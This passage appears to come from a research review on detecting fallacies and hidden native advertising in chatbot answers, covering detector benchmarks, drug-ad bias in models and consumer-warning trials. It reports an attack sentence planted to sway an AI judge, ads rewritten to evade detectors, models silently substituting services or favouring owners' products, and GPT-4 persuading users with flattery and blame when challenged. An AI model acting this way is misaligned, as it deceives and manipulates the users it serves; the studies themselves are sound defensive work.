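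With the yes-or-no question, the result reversed, and all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than the collection's own sound texts. This is probably because many of those texts fit none of the eight types but may still be badly argued. A model that must name a type answers "none" to a bad argument that fits no type, but it can answer "yes" when asked only whether the argument is bad. GPT-4 had also wrongly flagged fewer of Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's sound arguments when it didn't have to name a type. A developer might therefore ask a model whether an argument is bad before asking for its type, but only after testing this approach on that model.

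The researchers also ran their CoCoLoFa classifier on Touché's sound arguments. It flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of the ordinary sound texts in the Reddit corpus and 42.9% of the matched arguments based on that corpus. Touché's sound arguments are therefore harder to classify than the usual test material but easier than closely matched arguments, so the winner's false-positive rate of 16.9% might well be higher on matched arguments. The classifier flagged 36.6% of the same Touché arguments after Claude had rewritten them with knowledge of the labels, presumably because the rewriting made their schemes more obvious.

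### Training on nearly identical pairs

If classifiers confuse schemes with fallacies because their training data contains few sound arguments that resemble fallacious ones, developers could add some. For *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, one sound and one fallacious, that share their topic, structure and most of their words. In one pair, a man who has not eaten for 12 hours is "probably hungry" in the sound version and "must be a terrible guitar player" in the fallacious one.

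Singh trained one classifier on CoCoLoFa alone and another on CoCoLoFa plus the pairs. Both classifiers then judged 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit. Half of the arguments were sound, and about 60% of those contained expressions that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore".

| | CoCoLoFa only | With the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Fallacies caught among the 300 arguments | 84.0% | 95.3% |
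| Sound arguments wrongly flagged among the 300 | 64.0% | 26.7% |

The pairs helped a lot, and the standard test would have shown almost none of the improvement. But Singh trained each classifier only once, so luck may account for part of the difference. The fallacy in the guitar example is also too obvious to fool anyone, and a detector for advertisements needs training on fallacies that look reasonable. Scheme-matched pairs would probably be better for this, though Singh, Pathak and Singh did not test whether training on their arguments lowers the false-positive rate.

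Some of the improved classifier's remaining errors would matter to shoppers. It sometimes treated a fair concern about a conflict of interest, such as who had funded a study, as a personal attack. A shopper who points out that the manufacturer paid for a review has made a good argument, and a tool that discouraged it would help the seller. The classifier also missed some appeals to pity and some arguments that one event caused another just because it happened first.

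Singh also gave the same 300 arguments to two Llama models. Asked to classify each argument as "VALID" or "FALLACY", the smaller model wrongly flagged 9.3% of the sound ones, far fewer than the improved classifier. Asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, yes or no, it wrongly flagged 54.0%. The same change in wording raised the larger model's rate from 18.7% to 74.0%. The yes-or-no wording seemed to help Claude and GPT-4 with look-alikes, but it made both Llama models wrongly flag more sound arguments.

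Singh counts this sensitivity to wording against language models because users phrase their questions unpredictably. Shoppers who ask a chatbot whether an ad is fallacious therefore have good reason to distrust its answer. The objection is weaker for a finished tool, because its developer writes the prompt once and can test that exact wording.

### How many flags would be correct

Suppose a consumer group runs the Touché winner on 1,000 sales claims, and that its error rates on sales copy are the same as on Reddit comments. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) again depends on how common fallacies are:

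precision = (recall × share fallacious) ÷ (recall × share fallacious + false-positive rate × share sound)

With 100 fallacies, this is (0.783 × 0.1) ÷ (0.783 × 0.1 + 0.169 × 0.9), or 34%.

| Fallacies among 1,000 claims | Correctly flagged | Missed | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 22 | 152 | 34% |
| 500 | 392 | 108 | 85 | 82% |

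Both rows describe the same detector. Half of Touché's test arguments were fallacious, so the competition corresponds to the second row, and precision could be much lower on ordinary sales copy. For half of the flags to be correct, about 18% of the claims would have to be fallacious. The share of fallacious claims in AI-written sales copy is unknown.

The test included only 118 sound arguments, so the winner's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%. At those rates, if 100 of the 1,000 claims are fallacious, between 26% and 44% of its flags would be correct. The real figure could be above that range, because every sound argument in the competition resembled a fallacy, while sales copy also contains easy cases like the width of the chair, which should lead to fewer false alarms. It could also be below that range, because the detector has never been tested on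 advertisements, and detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar text.

A consumer group that wanted to publish a detector's flags without checking them would need a far better detector. If one claim in ten is fallacious and the detector catches 78.3% of fallacies, it must wrongly flag no more than about 1% of sound claims for 90% of its flags to be correct.

### Whether an advertiser could argue with the judge

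An argument might persuade the language model that is judging it. *How Susceptible Are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one model tried to change another's mind about a controversial topic, using either logical reasoning or fallacies. The fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical reasoning did, and GPT-4 69% more often. These are relative increases, so they don't show how often either model changed its mind. Changing its mind about a controversial topic also doesn't necessarily mean a model made a mistake.

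Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, avoided that last problem by using 1,952 questions with known answers, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. Their test, LoFa, first checked that a model answered correctly and did not change its answer when someone merely asserted a wrong one. The model then read up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all containing the same type of fallacy, and answered the question again after each. The table covers one of the four sets of questions and gives the share of cases in which the model still avoided the wrong answer at the end, including cases in which it expressed uncertainty.

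| Model | Average of ten fallacies | Appeal to authority | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 42.2% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.6% | 81.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.9% | 22.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 39.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.4% | 74.0% | 92.2% |

Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were one. The large Llama resisted most fallacies fairly well but failed to resist equivocation about four times in five. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, although it resisted 71% to 79% of them on the other three sets of questions. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to the other nine fallacies, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell from 39.2% to 37.3%.

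These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The arguments also combined fallacies with false facts that another model had invented. Shen and colleagues did not test the same false facts in well-constructed arguments, so a model that was misled may have been responding to the false evidence rather than the bad reasoning. None of the ten fallacies was an appeal to popularity, which is common in shops.

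A detector reads whatever the seller has written, even though it doesn't debate with the seller. An advertiser who knew that a language model would check the page could add an appeal to authority meant to sway the model, such as "Three professors of logic have confirmed that this recommendation is soundly reasoned." Neither experiment tested this kind of attack, and anyone who relies on a language model to check ads should test for it.

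### A short test for sales copy

A regulator, consumer group or advertiser could test a detector in six steps, several of them adapted from the audit that Singh, Pathak and Singh recommend for benchmarks:

1. Collect a few hundred real claims of the kind the detector will check. Have two people judge each one independently, with access to the facts about the product, and keep a record of where they disagree. Their judgements also give an estimate of how common fallacies are.
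2. For every fallacious claim, write a sound one with the same scheme and about the same length and tone, and another sound one with a different scheme. Ask people who haven't seen the detector's verdicts to confirm that both are sound.
3. Fix the prompt and settings before running the test. If the detector is a language model, try several wordings on a separate set of claims first.
4. Report the false-positive rate separately for ordinary sound claims and for look-alikes. Count the pairs in which the detector flags the fallacy and passes its sound counterpart, because a detector that flags everything, or nothing, gets none of these right.
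5. Calculate how many flags would be correct at the share of fallacies found in step 1. If people will see the flags without a human check, use at least 300 look-alikes, since even a detector that flags none of 300 could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%.
6. Add a sentence to each fallacious claim that vouches for its reasoning, such as the one about the professors of logic, and run the detector again. Count how many correct flags disappear.

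## How to find promotion hidden in a chatbot's answer

A fallacy detector can't flag an advertisement that contains no bad argument. Suppose someone asks a search chatbot for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker. The chatbot describes three machines, then asks whether the person would also like cold brew on the go, and recommends the Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co., which holds 750 ml, comes in a stylish blue and is "perfect" for tea or coffee. The passage about the bottle is an unlabelled advertisement, but it contains no fallacy. The size and colour are easy to check, and "perfect" is puffery.

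The example comes from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* (2026), a competition run alongside the one for fallacy detectors. Retrieval-augmented generation means that a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. The passage is a generated native ad, which is promotion that a language model blends into an ordinary answer. Newspapers have long carried native ads that look like articles, and according to *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), these work better when readers don't recognise them. Anyone checking a chatbot can search each answer for an inserted passage, or compare its answers with and without a sponsor.

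### What an advertiser might buy

In some proposals that Heineking and colleagues review, advertisers bid for a place in the answer. An auction might sell each paragraph separately and pick the winner by its bid, its relevance to the question and how likely a click is. The language model then writes the paragraph with the winning product in it. Advertisers could also bid for prominence, with a higher bid buying more words or a more visible position. In both cases the ad is still a passage that someone could find.

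Other proposals sell influence over the wording. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities, and an advertiser could pay to shift those probabilities. Suppose a chatbot has written "The Alder is comfortable" and the next word will probably be "but" or "and". One simple way to combine the chatbot's own model with one supplied by the manufacturer is a weighted average:

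P(next word) = (1 − w) × P(next word, chatbot's model) + w × P(next word, manufacturer's model)

The weight w grows with the manufacturer's bid. If the chatbot's model gives "but" a probability of 0.5, the manufacturer's model gives it 0.05, and w is 0.4, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.32. The chatbot will add a caveat about the Alder less often, but no answer contains a passage that the manufacturer bought.

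*Token-Level Advertising* (2026) tests this kind of bidding on questions about workouts, holidays and cars. Its quality score rewards relevant and accurate answers, but also ads that sound natural and don't intrude. Readers benefit from an answer that flows well, but natural, unobtrusive ads are also harder to recognise, so a high score doesn't show that the system treats readers fairly.

These are all proposals, and none is evidence that a major chatbot sells hidden promotion today. OpenAI and Google label their ads and say that advertising doesn't affect the substance of answers. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real ads written into chatbot answers, so researchers have had to insert their own.

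### A collection of planted ads

The largest test so far uses Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, a collection of 44,727 answers. Of these, 30,731 came from four services (Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat) in response to 9,062 mostly commercial queries, such as how to choose the right size of boys' shorts. The other 13,996 are copies of those answers into which a language model inserted an ad. The advertised products came from a search engine's sponsored results for the same queries.

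The labels record how a sentence got into an answer, which doesn't always match whether it promotes something. In the coffee example, the unpaid part calls one machine "a great choice for those with limited space" and recommends another that is "primarily a drip coffee maker". Both are labelled ad-free, although a chatbot may well pick up such phrases from manufacturers' websites, and a drip machine is a doubtful answer to the question. A detector trained on this collection therefore learns to recognise insertions, and an answer that passes may still contain sales talk.

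### Ads written to escape detection

An advertiser who knows that people use ad blockers can change the style of the ads. Heineking and colleagues sort styles by how openly they promote the product and whether they appeal to reasons or feelings. For the Alder, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Rational | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "The Alder is the one to buy: adjustable lumbar support and a five-year guarantee." | "You deserve evenings without an aching back. Fall in love with the Alder!" |
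| Covert | "Lumbar support helps over a long day, and on the Alder it adjusts." | "After a week in something like the Alder, you may still feel like dancing on Friday." |

The researchers trained seven detectors on the Webis collection, then had language models rewrite the 1,904 ads from the collection's test set in each style. The rewrites kept the product, its listed qualities and the surrounding answer the same. For covert rational ads, the instructions banned giveaway openings such as "consider" and "for those". In one set of tests, they also used newer models to write the ads.

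This table compares the original ads with the covert rational ads from the newer models, which were the hardest for most of the detectors to identify. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Heineking and colleagues report. It applies to both sets of ads because both were tested with the same 4,316 ad-free answers.

| Detector | What it classifies | Original ads caught | Covert rational ads caught | Ad-free answers wrongly flagged |
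|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Each token | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| BERT | Each token | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| ModernBERT | Pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% | 1.6% |
| MiniLM | Pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| MPNet | Pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% | 0.3% |
| Random forest | One sentence, by its words | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% |
| Support-vector machine | One sentence, by its average word meaning | 81.2% | 50.8% | 40% |

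The best detector was a version of ModernBERT that reads the whole answer and labels every token as part of a product name, an advertiser's name, other ad text or none of these. Its F1 fell only from 0.997 to 0.992. The last two detectors in the table are simple enough to run on almost any phone, which matters because people would want an ad blocker on their own devices. The random forest, which combines the predictions of many small sets of rules about the words in a sentence, had an F1 of 0.90 on the original ads but only 0.55 on the covert rational ones.

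False alarms matter more when ads are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain an ad. The best version of ModernBERT would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 2 other answers. The random forest would wrongly flag about 53 answers and catch 9 of the ads if they were in the original style, or 4 if they were in the covert rational style.

Overt ads were easier to detect than covert ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. Emotional ads were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28, perhaps because emotional appeals need extra vocabulary. A covert ad that gives reasons is therefore the most likely to get past an ad blocker, but it also offers an argumentation tool the most reasoning to analyze.

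The 98.9% comes from a test in which every ad had the same ingredients as those in training, and a language model had inserted each one into a finished answer. Heineking and colleagues have not yet tested answers that an advertiser has slanted throughout. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier detectors, whose good results are for inserted ad text, not subtler framing, redirection or shaping of preferences. For example, a chatbot could steer the man with the aching back to the Alder by telling him to look for a mesh back and a tilting headrest, since only the Alder has both. A detector trained to find product names would miss this promotion because the answer names no product.

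This method requires only the text of one answer, so a person can use it without help from the company that runs the chatbot.

### Locating an ad and removing it

An ad blocker must also detect where the ad starts and ends. Heineking and colleagues counted a passage as found only if the detector marked exactly the right words. ModernBERT's F1 score fell from 0.80 on the original ads to 0.69 on the covert rational ads from newer models, and BERT's fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

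Touché's competition has moved in the same direction. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (2025) set teams two tasks, writing ads that were difficult to detect and detecting ads in answers. Transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, were the most effective detectors that year. The 2026 edition dropped the writing and had three tasks:

- **Classify.** The program decides whether an answer contains an ad, and the organisers score it by F1.
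- **Locate.** It marks the characters that make up the ad, and gets credit for overlap with the correct passage.
- **Remove.** It rewrites the answer without the ad. People rate the result from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the query and correctness, and a language model rates it from 0 to 1.

In the coffee example, the model solution deletes the tea bottle and the question about cold brew on the go, which only introduced it. That leaves a good list of three machines. Removal is harder when the ad is one of the three entries, or the only recommendation, because a program that fills the gap may invent something. Deleting an ad also hides the fact that someone paid for part of the answer, which could help the reader judge the rest. Marking the passage may be more useful to a shopper than removing it.

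### Whether readers would notice without help

Tang and Shin (2026) argue in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that readers would probably miss ads in a chatbot's answer, which would make detection methods necessary. They also report that many participants in their research felt the AI had influenced their decisions, but such self-reports are weak evidence of how large that influence was. People can't easily say how an ad affected them if they never noticed it, and those who learn that a chatbot was advertising may blame it for choices they would have made anyway.

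Comparing people's actual choices can reveal promotion they don't notice. Salvi and colleagues did this in their e-book experiment, where many readers chose a promoted book without noticing any bias. An auditor can apply the same idea without shoppers by comparing the chatbot's answers.

### The same patient, with and without an advertisement

Omar and colleagues made such a comparison for drug advertisements in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. They tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient, given either the case alone or the case preceded by a real drug ad. The ad was clearly labelled as paid and described the drug without asking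 the model to recommend it.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. The whole study covered 258,559 responses. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026) gives the results by company. The increase was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect. In four combinations, the advertised drug went from 0% of choices to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

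A fallacy detector would probably find little wrong with the answers. The ads mostly changed which of several reasonable treatments a model recommended, and did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly unsuitable drugs. An answer that recommends dapagliflozin can include sound medical reasons for it. The patient isn't told that the recommendation might have been different without the ad, and nobody could discover this from the answer alone.

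Out of 100 responses with the ad, about 48 recommended the advertised drug, and about 35 would have done so without it. So the ad caused at least a quarter of those 48 recommendations, but nobody could tell which ones, because they look just like the rest. Comparing responses with and without an ad can show that a system is biased, but not that any particular patient received a biased answer.

The text contained some clues to the promotion. When the models explained their choice freely, responses that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Some overlap is expected even without copying, because a model that prefers a drug will mention its merits, and the ad lists the same merits. A better comparison would be with responses that chose the same drug without having received the ad. Only 29.9% of the free-text responses mentioned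 the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence didn't change, so a reader couldn't have used it as a warning.

The result applies to chatbots that receive the ad's text. OpenAI's chat model does not receive it by default, so the test is little guide to an ordinary ChatGPT answer with an ad below it. The result is more relevant when a user shares an ad with the chatbot, or when a shop puts a sponsor's copy into the chatbot's instructions. Omar and colleagues asked only one question per conversation, with one ad directly before it, and did not study whether the answers changed what doctors prescribed.

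### Favourites without a sponsor

The answer without an ad may still favor particular products. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from the Japan Science and Technology Agency and Osaka Metropolitan University, describes about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but on average the models' first choice was the same product 97.5% of the time. The models also tended to recommend original brands over generic versions, which could make treatment more expensive.

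These favourites limit what a comparison can find. If a model already recommends one brand 97.5% of the time, an ad for that brand can add at most 2.5 percentage points. An auditor would report almost no effect and have the least reason to suspect the company with the most entrenched advantage. An ad for a rival brand might have a large effect and still leave patients with a cheaper drug.

Promotion doesn't always come from a sponsor that an auditor can remove. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reviews audits from outside medicine. In one, models recommending AI products ranked their owners' products about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. In another, seven models that write code systematically favoured some providers over others and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had asked for. A preference that comes from training can't be switched off for a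 test, so an auditor needs an outside standard, such as benchmark scores, prices or a doctor's judgement of which drugs are equivalent.

### Running a comparison on a shop's chatbot

How well an auditor can isolate the effect of a sponsor depends mostly on access:

| Who is checking | What they can change | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The company, or a regulator with access to its system | The sponsor alone | The model's existing favourites |
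| A researcher using the same model through a programming interface | The instructions, or an ad placed before the question | The shop may give the model different instructions |
| A consumer group using the public chatbot | The account, the subscription or the date | Any of these may also change the model, the stock or the prices |

A consumer group could ask a chatbot the same question on a plan with ads and on one without. But the more expensive, ad-free plan may also use a better model, so a difference between the answers would not necessarily come from advertising.

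Language models vary their answers from one request to the next, so comparing one answer with the sponsor to one without shows almost nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 35% to 47.6%, an auditor needs about 240 answers with the sponsor and 240 without. With 50 of each, the auditor would miss that change about three times in four. The auditor also needs many different questions, because 240 answers to a single question about back pain show only how the chatbot treats that question.

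Counting recommendations is only the start. For the Alder, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Alder not sponsored | Alder sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend the Alder first | 30% | 45% |
| Average words about the Alder | 40 | 75 |
| Answers that mention a drawback of the Alder | 60% | 20% |
| Answers that mention a drawback of a rival | 60% | 65% |
| Answers that give the cost of returning the Alder | 50% | 15% |

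Every sentence in these answers could be true and every argument sound. The third and last rows are the most revealing because they show what the chatbot stopped mentioning. The cost of a return is one answer to Walton's critical question about a purchase's other consequences. An auditor can add rows for the other critical questions, such as whether the chatbot mentions a cheaper alternative. A program can count words reliably, but identifying drawbacks takes judgement, so whoever marks them shouldn't know which answers had a sponsor.

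An auditor who can't remove the sponsor can still compare how an answer describes sponsored and rival products, using only the answer and a list of sponsors. But a sponsored chair may get a longer and warmer description because it is better. Salvi and colleagues ruled this out by choosing the sponsored books at random. An outside auditor can't do that and must instead look up whether the Alder has drawbacks that the chatbot left out.

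### Adding argument analysis

An argumentation tool's task is easier once someone has found the promotion. Evidence of payment shows that the chatbot's answer was promotional, so the fact that it mentions no drawbacks is not evidence that there are none.

In the tea bottle example, the tool would first fill in the conclusion, that the person should buy the bottle, and then identify the scheme as practical reasoning. The person wanted a budget-friendly way to make cold brew coffee. The ad gives the bottle's capacity and colour but not its price, so it leaves the most obvious critical question unanswered. It also doesn't explain how a bottle designed for tea compares with the coffee makers listed above it. A shopper could use either point without anyone having to decide whether the ad commits a fallacy.

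But the tool can only analyse the passage it receives. If the ad detector marks the sentence about the bottle's capacity but misses the one about its uses, the tool loses part of the argument and may wrongly report that the seller left out information that is in the chatbot's answer. Giving the tool the whole answer with the ad marked is therefore safer. The tool can also check whether the unpaid recommendations answer the questions that the ad doesn't.

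When promotion is found by comparing many answers, there may be no passage for the tool to mark. The tool would have to analyze how the chatbot's answers differ with and without the sponsor. For example, it could list the critical questions that the chatbot usually answers without the sponsor but usually leaves open with it. The list would show an investigator where to look, but not how those questions should be answered.

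### Recommenders that show both sides

A shop could make omissions easier to see in the first place by using an argumentation-based recommender. Such a system stores reasons for and against each product, records which reasons attack which, and recommends a product if the case for it survives. Suppose it has three arguments about the Alder:

1. The Alder suits this customer because its lumbar support adjusts.
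2. It doesn't suit him because the seat is too deep for someone of his height. This attacks the first argument.
3. The depth of the seat adjusts too. This attacks the second.

A common rule is to accept an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the system accepts it and rejects the second. That leaves the first with no remaining attacker, so the system recommends the chair. If the seat does not adjust, the system drops the third argument and withdraws the recommendation. The customer can see every step and disagree with any of them.

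If the manufacturer has the second argument deleted, the system still recommends the Alder but lists no reasons against it, while every rival has two or three. That gap is much easier to notice than a sentence missing from a paragraph of advice. A clever seller would fill it with something harmless, such as "available in only two colours". To prevent this, the system could answer the same questions about every product, covering price, returns, fit and evidence, and show "unknown" where it has no answer.

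Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of layout helps. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) followed up an earlier finding that most leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions hinted at the sponsorship. They report that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This is probably because a table puts the two fares side by side, which makes it harder for a model to recommend the more expensive one without explanation.

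But a table is not an argumentation-based recommender, and Maier and colleagues tested models rather than shoppers. The sponsor's chatbot still writes the table, so it can choose columns in which the sponsored product does well. A better test would repeat the e-book experiment, with the sponsored product again chosen at random. Some shoppers would see ordinary sales copy, some a table designed by the seller, and some a table with fixed questions and its gaps marked "unknown". If only the last group chose the sponsored product less often, the benefit would come from the questions rather than the table format.

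## Whether warnings help the consumer

A shop that profits from one-sided advice has little reason to show its gaps in a table, so shoppers may have to rely on warnings from someone else's tool. Suppose a tool has correctly flagged the sentence "The Alder is our best-selling chair, so it's the right one for your back." Its makers could use the flag, or what they know about such claims, in four ways:

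| Method | What the shopper sees |
|---|---|
| Bare label | "Fallacy: appeal to popularity" |
| Label with an explanation | "Fallacy: appeal to popularity. Few people buy this chair for a bad back, so its sales say little about yours." |
| Critical question | "Do people buy this chair because it helps their backs?" |
| Training beforehand | A short lesson on best-seller claims before shopping, and nothing on the page |

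None of the trials below compared all four, and most used political or news content. They also measured different outcomes. Someone can recognise a bad argument and still buy the product, so the few trials that recorded choices are the most useful here.

### Labels, with and without a reason

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat with a model that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that aim. The conversation moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

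Almost everyone in the second group remembered the label. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from it. A shopper might learn something new from the word "fallacy", but one who doesn't know what an appeal to popularity is would learn only that something is wrong.

The longer disclosure worked, but it explained what the chatbot was trying to do, whereas a fallacy explanation describes the flaw in an argument. The researchers measured opinions only once after the chat, so it is unknown how long the protection lasted.

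An explained warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly lowered trust in it. But participants who saw these warnings still felt about as sure they were in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The banners may have had a small effect that the study missed, but the results rule out one as large as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

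The difference may be that this chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, which gives them little reason to look for faults. A sales chatbot often does the same when it tells readers that a book is exactly what they asked for. That could help explain why the "Sponsored" label and warning had no significant effect in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The confidence interval excludes a drop of about 17 points in the share choosing sponsored books, which is the drop needed to halve the effect of the sales copy.

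In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to highlight 14 propaganda techniques in news articles, with an explanation, background information or both. They divided 506 people into five groups. Three groups read one article with the extension and a second without it. A control group read only the second article, and a fifth group read it after an overview of the techniques.

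Users of the tool scored higher than the control group on questionnaires about critical thinking while they had it. The advantage disappeared with the second article, and there was still no consistent difference between the groups a week later, when 424 of the participants read a third article. Even the immediate gain is uncertain, because the tool's users and the control group had read different articles. People felt more aware of propaganda with the tool, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements.

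### Questions and lessons

The best evidence for critical questions comes from *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some received no help, some received an AI's explanation, and some received the same kind of information phrased as a question. The questions helped people spot flawed statements better than the explanations did, even though the AI was always right. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds. That could help a shopper who has time to look up reviews. But these participants were asked to judge logic, and a shopper who only wants to buy a chair may ignore the question.

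Two browser tools already ask readers such questions. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes one that highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests web searches and asks questions. Its 18 test users paid more attention to what they read, though some found it didn't suit their reasons for reading. *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 high-school students would mostly not have asked the tool's questions by themselves. That is a good reason to show the questions, but neither study measured what people decided or how long any benefit lasted.

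In the largest trial of advice given beforehand, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans who discussed politics with a language model. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that such models can have motives other than giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This reduced the change in their opinions by 48%, which was only about 2 points out of 100. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference.

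In the first experiment, participants chose which of two housing organisations should get $100. Orchinik and Rand combined this choice with answers to four opinion questions and did not report it separately, so the effect on the donation is unknown. They measured everything right after the conversation.

A general warning of this kind doesn't require a fallacy detector. If it worked as well in shops, a consumer group could get part of the benefit by telling shoppers that a chatbot may be trying to sell them something.

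There is less evidence that teaching people about particular fallacies helps. Hoferer and colleagues' overview of propaganda techniques made no significant difference to critical thinking, either immediately or a week later. They do cite earlier research in which short videos improved people's resistance to propaganda on social media. Lim and colleagues note that such effects tend to fade unless people refresh what they learned.

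*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a program that tries to teach through debate instead of a lecture. LFTutor looks for the weak part of each reply and responds to it. If someone insists that the best-selling chair must be good for backs, LFTutor would ask for evidence. If they answer that a million people own one, it would challenge the assumption that those people bought it for their backs. If they give a complete argument with a clear flaw, it would refute the argument. A second model checks that each of LFTutor's responses follows the chosen strategy.

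Twenty people debated both LFTutor and an ordinary chatbot about statements from US presidential debates. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chatbot 3.35. The researchers did not test whether participants could recognise a new fallacy afterwards, so the ratings give little evidence about whether they learned from the lessons.

### The missing shopping trial

Only the e-book experiment recorded what people chose in a shop, and its label identified sponsored books rather than bad arguments. None of these trials put a fallacy label, an explanation or a critical question next to a sales claim and then recorded purchases, or tested whether a lesson on fallacies changed what people bought.

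A suitable trial would ask shoppers to choose among several similar chairs. One seller would argue badly from popularity, and another would make the same kind of argument well. Researchers would randomly assign shoppers to one of the four methods or to no warning. A good warning should make shoppers less likely to choose the first seller's chair without putting them off the second seller's. The shoppers could return a month later to buy something else without the tool, which would show whether they had learned anything.

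### Arguing with the chatbot

A shopper who doubts a claim can also challenge the chatbot directly. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, a *Harvard Business Review* article (Stackpole, 2026), describes a study involving 244 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. When they challenged an AI's analysis, it responded with more rhetoric instead of reconsidering.

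The article is based on the research paper "GenAI as a Power Persuader", by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, published by the MIT business school where Kellogg works, puts the number of consultants at 72. These were the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, so they are probably a subset of the 244, though neither account explains the difference.

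The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first added supporting statistics. Under more pressure, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort, but its conclusion stayed the same. If the questions continued, the replies used a wider range of tactics, including claims about GPT-4's own credibility. One reply contained an apology for the "confusion" and blamed the consultant for not providing financial data.

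Neither account gives the number of consultants who accepted a wrong answer because of this. Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. A model asked to justify a recommendation will naturally give reasons, which is not always manipulation. But Walsh reports that GPT-4 repeatedly defended its conclusion even when it was wrong, and the model had no instructions to sell anything.

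Other models give in too easily. Shi and colleagues had plain GPT-4o teach simulated students who defended a fallacy, and it held its position in only 9% of the dialogues. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a trend towards sycophancy, or undue agreement with users, in newer models. So a shopper who objects to the Alder may get a stubborn defence or a quick concession, depending on the model and its instructions, and neither is good evidence about the chair.

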